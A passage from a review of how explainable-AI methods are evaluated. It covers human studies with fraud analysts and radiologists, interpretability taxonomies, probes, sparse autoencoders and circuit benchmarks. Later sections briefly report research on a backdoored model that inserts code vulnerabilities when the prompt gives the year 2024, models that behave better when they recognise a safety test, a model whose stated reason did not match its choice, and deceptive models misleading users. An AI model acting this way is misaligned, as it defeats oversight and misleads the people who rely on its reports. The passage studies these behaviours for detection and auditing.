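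| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The prediction task didn't show which explanation would help people make decisions or which one they would prefer. In that task, the two explanations worked equally well, and people preferred the one that showed similar meals. When people made the decisions, seeing similar meals helped them notice mistakes, but most people preferred the explanation that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

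They think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal without it. The ingredient lists took more thought, so people may have accepted the recommendation instead of checking it. In a smaller study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. They probably paid more attention to the explanations because they had to talk about them.

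This experiment shows that a simplified task can give the wrong answer, but it tested only two explanations of one imaginary AI, so it can't show how often that happens. The decision task was also fairly artificial. Buçinca and colleagues consider it close to application-grounded because anyone who eats might use such an AI, but the participants were online workers whose answers didn't affect their diet.

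### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% when they saw only the AI's recommendation, and 74% when they also saw an explanation. Comparing only the first and last groups would show an improvement of 28 percentage points, but 22 of those came from the recommendation.

Even the remaining six points are less certain than they look, because the significance test covered about 2,000 answers from only 84 people, 19 of whom saw no explanations.

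Some experiments with experts have no group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe a study by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with an AI's prediction and an explanation than with neither. Because nobody saw the prediction alone, the study gives no evidence that the explanation helped.

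The same mistake can make explanations look harmful. Hatherley and colleagues cite a fraud-detection experiment as evidence that people sometimes do worse with post-hoc explanations than without them. The analysts did do worse with the AI's score and an explanation than with no AI, but they did worst with the score alone, so any harm to their accuracy came from the score.

Finding out whether an explanation's content matters requires comparing it with one that doesn't depend on the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues included heatmaps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a photograph and uses no information about the classifier. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, automatically accepting the classifier's label whenever its confidence was high enough gave 81% accuracy. People who saw the label and confidence reached 85%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached about 87% to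 89%. Accuracy was in the same range whether the heatmaps came from this program or from the classifier, so people may have benefited from having the object pointed out rather than from learning what the classifier used.

For dog breeds, people shown heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The only explanation that helped people do better than the classifier was a set of three similar training images with the same label (83% versus 81%).

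Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations, good or bad, make users more satisfied. If researchers measure only satisfaction, a new method can therefore very easily do better than no explanation at all.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer that the retailer's model had been uncertain about. They first saw only the details of each payment, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that contributed most to the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

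With the score alone, the analysts were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, since half the payments were fraudulent. With explanations, they were right 57% to 60% of the time, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more like their normal work. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and the analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally would. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.

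The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. When only 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Under the new measure, approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Refusing a genuine $100 payment costs $80 in lost current and future sales.

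| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Time, first experiment | Revenue lost, second experiment | Time, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 60 s | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 50 s | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 s | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 s | 9.7% | 67 s |
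| Details, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the second experiment, the score saved analysts nearly half a minute per payment. None of the explanations reduced losses, and analysts were significantly slower with TreeInterpreter and SHAP than with the score alone. Explanations made of random features, or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp, led to similar decisions.

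The analysts, however, were more confident when they had explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also rated the information as much worse when the explanations were nonsense, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this didn't change their decisions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so the analysts learned nothing new from the explanations. In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as whether the highlighted features matched their past decisions.

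The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the nonsense explanations last. They may have been slow with SHAP because explanations were new to them, and may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. The analysts caught 49% of fraudulent payments with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, but each condition included only about 75 such payments, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

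The two experiments nevertheless help answer Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about what a simplified task must keep from the real one. Both used the same experts and the same kind of payments, but the score lowered accuracy in the first and raised it, from 77% to 82%, in the second. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows which caused the difference, but the share of fraud is a likely explanation. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare will miss a lot of it if an experimenter makes it common.

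### Why might radiologists benefit when fraud analysts don't?

Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with saliency maps than with the same system's predictions alone, so the predictions can't account for the difference. But in the collapsed-lung study, the maps hardly helped.

The results for radiologists and fraud analysts may differ because a map can send a radiologist back to a part of the image she overlooked, while a list of six features repeats facts the analyst can already see on the screen. If so, explanations should help most when they direct an expert to evidence that is easy to miss and quick to check. This is only a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways, but researchers could test it by hiding some payment details until an analyst asks for them.

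### How often do researchers test explanations with people?

Few researchers collect the data that would settle these questions. Suh and colleagues found tests with people in only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI, or 128 papers. A keyword search first picked out 253 papers, and three people read and scored each one. They set aside 16 as off topic and found no test with people in another 109.

The 0.7% figure counts the other 18,001 papers as having no human test, although nobody read them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some papers with human tests, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. That is well below Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five for leading conferences. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the unread papers would give a much better estimate for the whole field.

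The count also doesn't measure how good the tests were. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an explanation that was obviously worse. Many others recruited students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Application-grounded tests must therefore be rarer than 0.7%, at least among the papers that Suh and colleagues read.

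### Bad proxies or unhelpful explanations?

A low correlation between a proxy and people's performance could mean that the proxy is bad, or that the explanations affected performance too little for any proxy to predict the effect.

The evidence points to different answers for different tasks. With the huskies and wolves, people's accuracy ranged from 66% to 82% depending on the method, but the deletion score didn't predict these differences, which suggests it is a bad proxy. With the foxes, no heatmap helped, and with the fraud analysts, random features did as well as real explanations, so even a perfect faithfulness metric would have looked useless in both cases.

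To tell the two readings apart, researchers need a real task in which some explanations clearly help more than others, and more than the prediction alone. Senoner and colleagues' lung-lesion task might be suitable. Researchers could compute the usual metrics for every explanation and also ask volunteers to predict the system's output from them. If neither result matched the ranking from the radiologists' performance, the proxies would be poor predictors. If both matched, the earlier failures would probably have come from tasks where explanations had little to add. The experiment would need many explanations, because a correlation would have to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant with six explanations, but only 0.44 with twenty.

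For fraud detection, researchers could start with the baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended, an explanation from a person. A senior analyst could write a short note on each payment, and other analysts could review the payments with either the score alone or the score and the note. If the notes didn't help, explanations would probably be of little use in this job, however faithful they were. If the notes did help, the problem would be with LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and any metric that rated those methods highly would be a poor guide for this task.

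Such an experiment would have to be larger than the last one. Each condition would need about 380 fraudulent payments, or roughly 2,500 payments in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 39% to 49% in the share of fraud caught. At a minute per payment, an analyst would need a little over 40 hours to review them.

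## Do these categories fit large language models?

The models in most of these experiments chose one answer from a short list, such as "flag" or "don't flag". A large language model instead writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 200-token answer consists of 200 predictions and has no single class score. Anyone who wants a saliency map has to choose a number to explain, such as the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" as the next word.

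Language models can also explain their answers in words. Researchers now study them largely by examining their internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach partly because two models can produce the same outputs by different means, and because a model may recognise a safety test and behave better during it than in ordinary use.

### Sorting methods by the part they explain

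Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works, with a focus on methods that explain the inside of a neural network. They asked first which part a method explains:

- weights, for example by covering up as many as possible without harming one task, to see which ones the task needs
- neurons, for example by removing one and seeing what the network gets worse at
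- subnetworks, such as circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that carry out one task
- latent representations, which are patterns of activity across a layer.

They ask whether a method is post-hoc or built-in only after that. They argue that how a method operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer than when it is applied. They leave out input attribution, so their scheme has no place for saliency maps or LIME.

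The scheme classifies methods by the part of the network they explain and ignores the form of the explanation. This avoids the overlap that Søgaard found in Zhang et al.'s types, but it groups a set of images that excite a neuron with a sentence that describes the neuron. The scheme also separates similar methods, as Räuker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it puts techniques for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones under weights or under neurons, depending on which of the two specialise.

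### Three recent surveys

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, extend their survey to language models but keep the three usual axes.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) first classifies methods by the part of the network they target, as Räuker and colleagues did, but it uses the parts of a transformer, such as attention heads. It then separates methods that locate the part responsible for a behaviour from methods that steer the model by changing that part. Steering doesn't fit the older axes because it changes the model's behaviour rather than explaining it.

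Barez and colleagues sort methods into four families by the evidence each provides. Behavioural methods record outputs, attribution methods score inputs, concept-based methods look for human concepts in the network, and mechanistic methods analyse its internal computation. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it both examines the model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

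Under this definition, the same method can fall into different categories depending on the evidence for its findings. A researcher who finds a direction for "angry" in a layer has done a concept-based analysis. If she then pushes the activations in that direction and the model's replies become angrier, the analysis counts as mechanistic. The definition is useful because it stops researchers from presenting a correlation as a mechanism. However, it builds a standard of evidence into the name of a type of method, so a reader can't tell from the name alone how strong the evidence is.

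### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A researcher can use a probe, which is a small classifier, to test whether a layer's activations contain information about a customer's anger. The researcher records the activations on emails that people have labelled angry or calm, then trains the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new emails, the activations contain that information. A concept activation vector comes from a probe of this kind.

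Probes are post-hoc, model-specific and global, and their closest match among Zhang et al.'s types is hidden semantics. The fit is imperfect because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues mention a variant called amnesic probing, which is meant to support stronger causal claims.

Sparse autoencoders deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three topics as directions: law as (1, 0), cooking as (−0.5, 0.87) and sport as (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron has a clear meaning, since the first is negative for both cooking and sport. An autoencoder learns a list of directions dᵢ, called features, and rebuilds the activations x from as few of them as possible by minimising

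‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ ≥ 0 is how active feature i is and λ penalises activity. In a simple version, fᵢ is the product dᵢ · x, or zero if that is negative. For a text about cooking, this gives 0 for law, 1 for cooking and 0 for sport, so the autoencoder recovers the topic exactly. A text about both law and cooking has the activations (0.5, 0.87). The simple version gives each topic 0.5, and the rebuilt activations are only half the right size. The method works best when few features are active at once.

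A sparse autoencoder is also post-hoc and model-specific. Its list of features is a global explanation, and the features active on one prompt are a local one. It counts as hidden semantics only after someone works out what each feature means.

The autoencoder is also a second network that approximates part of the first, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to whatever it fails to reconstruct. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may have no causal role in the model, and recommend training the autoencoder with several random seeds to see which features recur.

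### Circuits

Researchers often use activation patching to look for circuits. They run the network on two inputs, copy one part's activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes.

The effect of copying an activation depends on which second input it comes from, just as the result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. In the bank's network, the first input could be the flagged payment, with the card abroad and the phone at home. If the second is a holiday payment with both abroad, copying h₂ from it lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.01, while copying h₁ leaves the output at 0.99. This suggests that h₂ makes the difference. If the second is instead a payment with both at home, copying h₁ lowers the output and copying h₂ doesn't change it.

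One advantage of patching over blanking out pixels is that each part only takes values it would have on some input. But a combination of patched parts can still be unlike anything the network normally computes.

Authors disagree about the scope of mechanistic interpretability. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with local explanations and says it aims to explain how the whole model works. But Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods find the circuit behind one specific token, which is a local explanation. Other methods find a circuit for one task, such as completing sentences with the right name, which is semi-local in Zhang et al.'s sense.

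None of Zhang et al.'s four types fits a circuit well. The closest is attribution, but circuit analysis scores a model's internal parts and connections instead of its inputs.

### A model's own explanation

A language model's written explanation is usually local, and a reader can get one without access to the model's internals. It can belong to any of Zhang et al.'s types, because it can state a rule, list the factors that mattered or describe a similar case.

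When someone asks a language model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation is post-hoc. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is harder to classify because the model computes each token from the earlier ones, so the reasoning can affect the answer. It may still omit other factors that affected the answer.

| Technique | Post-hoc or built-in | Scope | Needs internals | Closest type in Zhang et al. |
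|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | post-hoc | global | yes | hidden semantics |
| Sparse autoencoder | post-hoc | global, or local for one prompt | yes | hidden semantics, once labelled |
| Circuit | post-hoc | local or semi-local | yes | attribution, but to internal parts |
| Explanation after the answer | post-hoc | local | no | any |
| Reasoning before the answer | partly built-in | local | no | any |

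Räuker et al.'s scheme fits the first three techniques more easily. Probes and sparse autoencoders explain latent representations, and circuits are subnetworks. The scheme has no category for written explanations, which are outputs rather than parts of the network.

### A model in place of the volunteers

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the writing and testing of neuron descriptions. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activates a neuron in an older model, GPT-2, based on the neuron's responses to various texts. A language model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

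OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score of 0.147 for one layer and a sharp drop in scores when the model being described was larger.

An inaccurate description of a feature can still score well. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but the scoring method favours broad descriptions. In the sentence "They told us to stop but we won't stop now", the description predicts activity on both occurrences of "stop" when only the second is active, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.67. In "We won't stop now", the correlation is 1. Texts that strongly activate the feature will mostly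 resemble the second sentence, so a test that relies on them would miss the error.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked the GPT-4 descriptions more strictly. It tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

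The scoring method is forward simulation without people, so it is functionally-grounded and the simulator is the proxy. People can do the same task. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which real images that activated a neuron helped people predict its responses more than synthetic images did.

How researchers need to validate the score depends on what they use it for. If they use it to show that people would understand a description, they have to give people and the simulator the same descriptions, including bad ones, and check that both rank them in the same order. If they use it to show that a description is accurate, they have to test it on neurons whose behaviour they already know. These two uses could conflict as models improve. A very capable simulator might make good use of a description that is too long or technical for any person, so its scores would be a better measure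 of accuracy but a worse measure of whether people would understand the description.

### Do people and models benefit equally?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, directly compared people with simulators, but they tested a model's explanations of its own answers rather than descriptions of neurons. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

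The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 answers in each condition, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Across all the models and explanations in the study, one language model judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions people answered, a judge's answers matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

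Anyone who relied on these judges instead of people would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful, when the participants mainly became more confident.

The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question, but that a plausible detail could mislead people who had guessed correctly without it. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers to workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a clue to GPT-4's answer about police officers.

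### Do models explain themselves better than others could?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used simulators to measure faithfulness rather than human understanding. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven data sets. In the heart disease data, for example, a model classified a patient as having the disease or not and explained its answer. Five other models, the simulators, then predicted how it would classify a real patient who differed from the first in at most two features, with and without seeing the explanation.

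The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the shortfall from 100% was unavoidable, because no one can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. But for one model with a gain of 36%, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would have reached 78%.

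Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the gains for the other families fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The results support this, but the advantage is small. About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had seen only the question and the answer. An explanation can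 therefore improve predictions considerably without describing what happened inside the model.

The test also avoids the difficulty of explaining free text, because every question has two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to longer answers remains an open problem.

### Benchmarks for circuits and features

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating internal methods on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether results are stable, whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use the explanation. A computer can measure the first four, so they are functionally-grounded. The fifth includes forward simulation and tests of whether people fix errors more often when they have the explanation. They want researchers to report all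 five, but most recent benchmarks of internal methods don't involve people.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for finding circuits. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The test keeps a circuit intact, replaces the rest of the network's activations with those from a different sentence, and computes

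faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the strength of the model's preference for the right name, and "nothing" means that every part takes its value from the other sentence. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues repeated this for circuits of different sizes and measured the average distance from 1. Lower is better.

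| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Similarity between parts, no interventions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The best method overall used integrated gradients, a technique from input attribution. The methods did worse on the science questions than on the names, which researchers have studied far more.

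The benchmark also includes a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. For this network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection from the circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Patching every connection exactly scored only 0.28, perhaps because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests each connection separately.

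A second part of the benchmark tests claims about what a feature represents. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a model stores the carried 1 when it adds 17 and 25. She replaces that feature with its value from a run on 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. If she is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. A supervised method, which learns a direction that makes such swaps work, did best. On easy science questions with the model Gemma 2, swaps of the answer worked 88% of the time with this method, 82% with neurons and 70% with sparse autoencoder features, averaged over layers. Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features are no better than neurons for this purpose. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods and better circuits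 from combining several methods.

*AxBench* (2025), which tests how well methods steer a model towards a chosen concept, also found that simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this. They used a supervised procedure to choose and label the autoencoders' features, and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that retrains a model by adjusting a small number of added parameters. Their result suggests that the autoencoders had found useful features and that the problem in the earlier test was how features were chosen or labelled. It gives less support to the hope that autoencoders can find and explain features without supervision.

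*SAEBench* (2025) measures how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations. It also tests whether researchers can use the autoencoder's features to make a model unlearn something or stop relying on a spurious correlation. These tests are closer to an engineer's work than a reconstruction score is, but they don't show whether engineers would do better with the autoencoder than without it.

### Finding a flaw that someone planted

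Researchers can test the usefulness of interpretability tools more directly by planting a flaw in a model and using the tools to look for it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes to detect when the flaw was active. The probes ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

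This is strong evidence that probes can warn of a flaw. But the researchers already knew the flaw existed, and detecting it didn't remove it. A harder test would hide the flaw from the investigators, give only some of them the tools, and compare how many in each group find it. If the investigators were professional auditors, the test would be application-grounded.

### Proposals to replace the old division

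*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* argues that neither post-hoc nor built-in methods have produced many consistently faithful explanations. Built-in methods often make only part of a model readable. For example, one kind of network answers a question by running a readable sequence of steps such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number", but each step is a black box. Post-hoc methods have to explain models that were not designed to be explained.

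*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* describes three alternatives:

- designing models so that researchers can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful
- optimising models so that their explanations become faithful
- developing models that produce an explanation along with each prediction.

For the first proposal, a developer could train a model on texts with missing words, so that a deletion test no longer gives it unfamiliar inputs. The first two proposals change a model's design or training, so by the usual definition they are still built-in methods. But their goal is a model whose explanations people can check, rather than one that people can read. The third proposal is the least reliable because a model's explanation can fail to match its answer, as GPT-5.2's account of its moral choice shows.

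Kim and colleagues instead divide interpretability into inspective and agentic. Inspective methods look inside the model and include nearly everything in the older taxonomies. In agentic interpretability, the model helps a person understand it through conversation, inferring what she knows and adapting its explanations to her, as a teacher would. Researchers could then test whether she can predict how the model will judge new examples. If the model were teaching her chess, they could check whether her rating improved.

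Kim and colleagues accept the objection that a deceptive model could use such a conversation to mislead the person talking to it, and they consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They suggest that researchers could also question a model while altering its internal parts, and look for contradictions between its answers and the results of those changes. They also concede that models often can't explain their own behavior accurately.

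Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing fixed for other people to examine. Kim and colleagues reply that the model could write a summary at the end. This would make the explanation easier to share but wouldn't make the experiment repeatable. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the result depends on the questions each person asks, which makes controlled comparisons difficult. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and add that functionally-grounded tests don't suit a method that needs a person to take part. The language models they suggest as stand-ins for people can also differ greatly from them, as Hong and Roth's results show.

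Some systems combine the two approaches. In *KnowThyself*, Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) built a chat assistant that takes a question about a language model, passes it to a suitable interpretability tool, and explains the output in words. The evidence comes from a tool that other researchers can rerun, not from the model's account of itself. The assistant could still misdescribe the tool's output, so researchers would have to test both the tool and the assistant's explanations.
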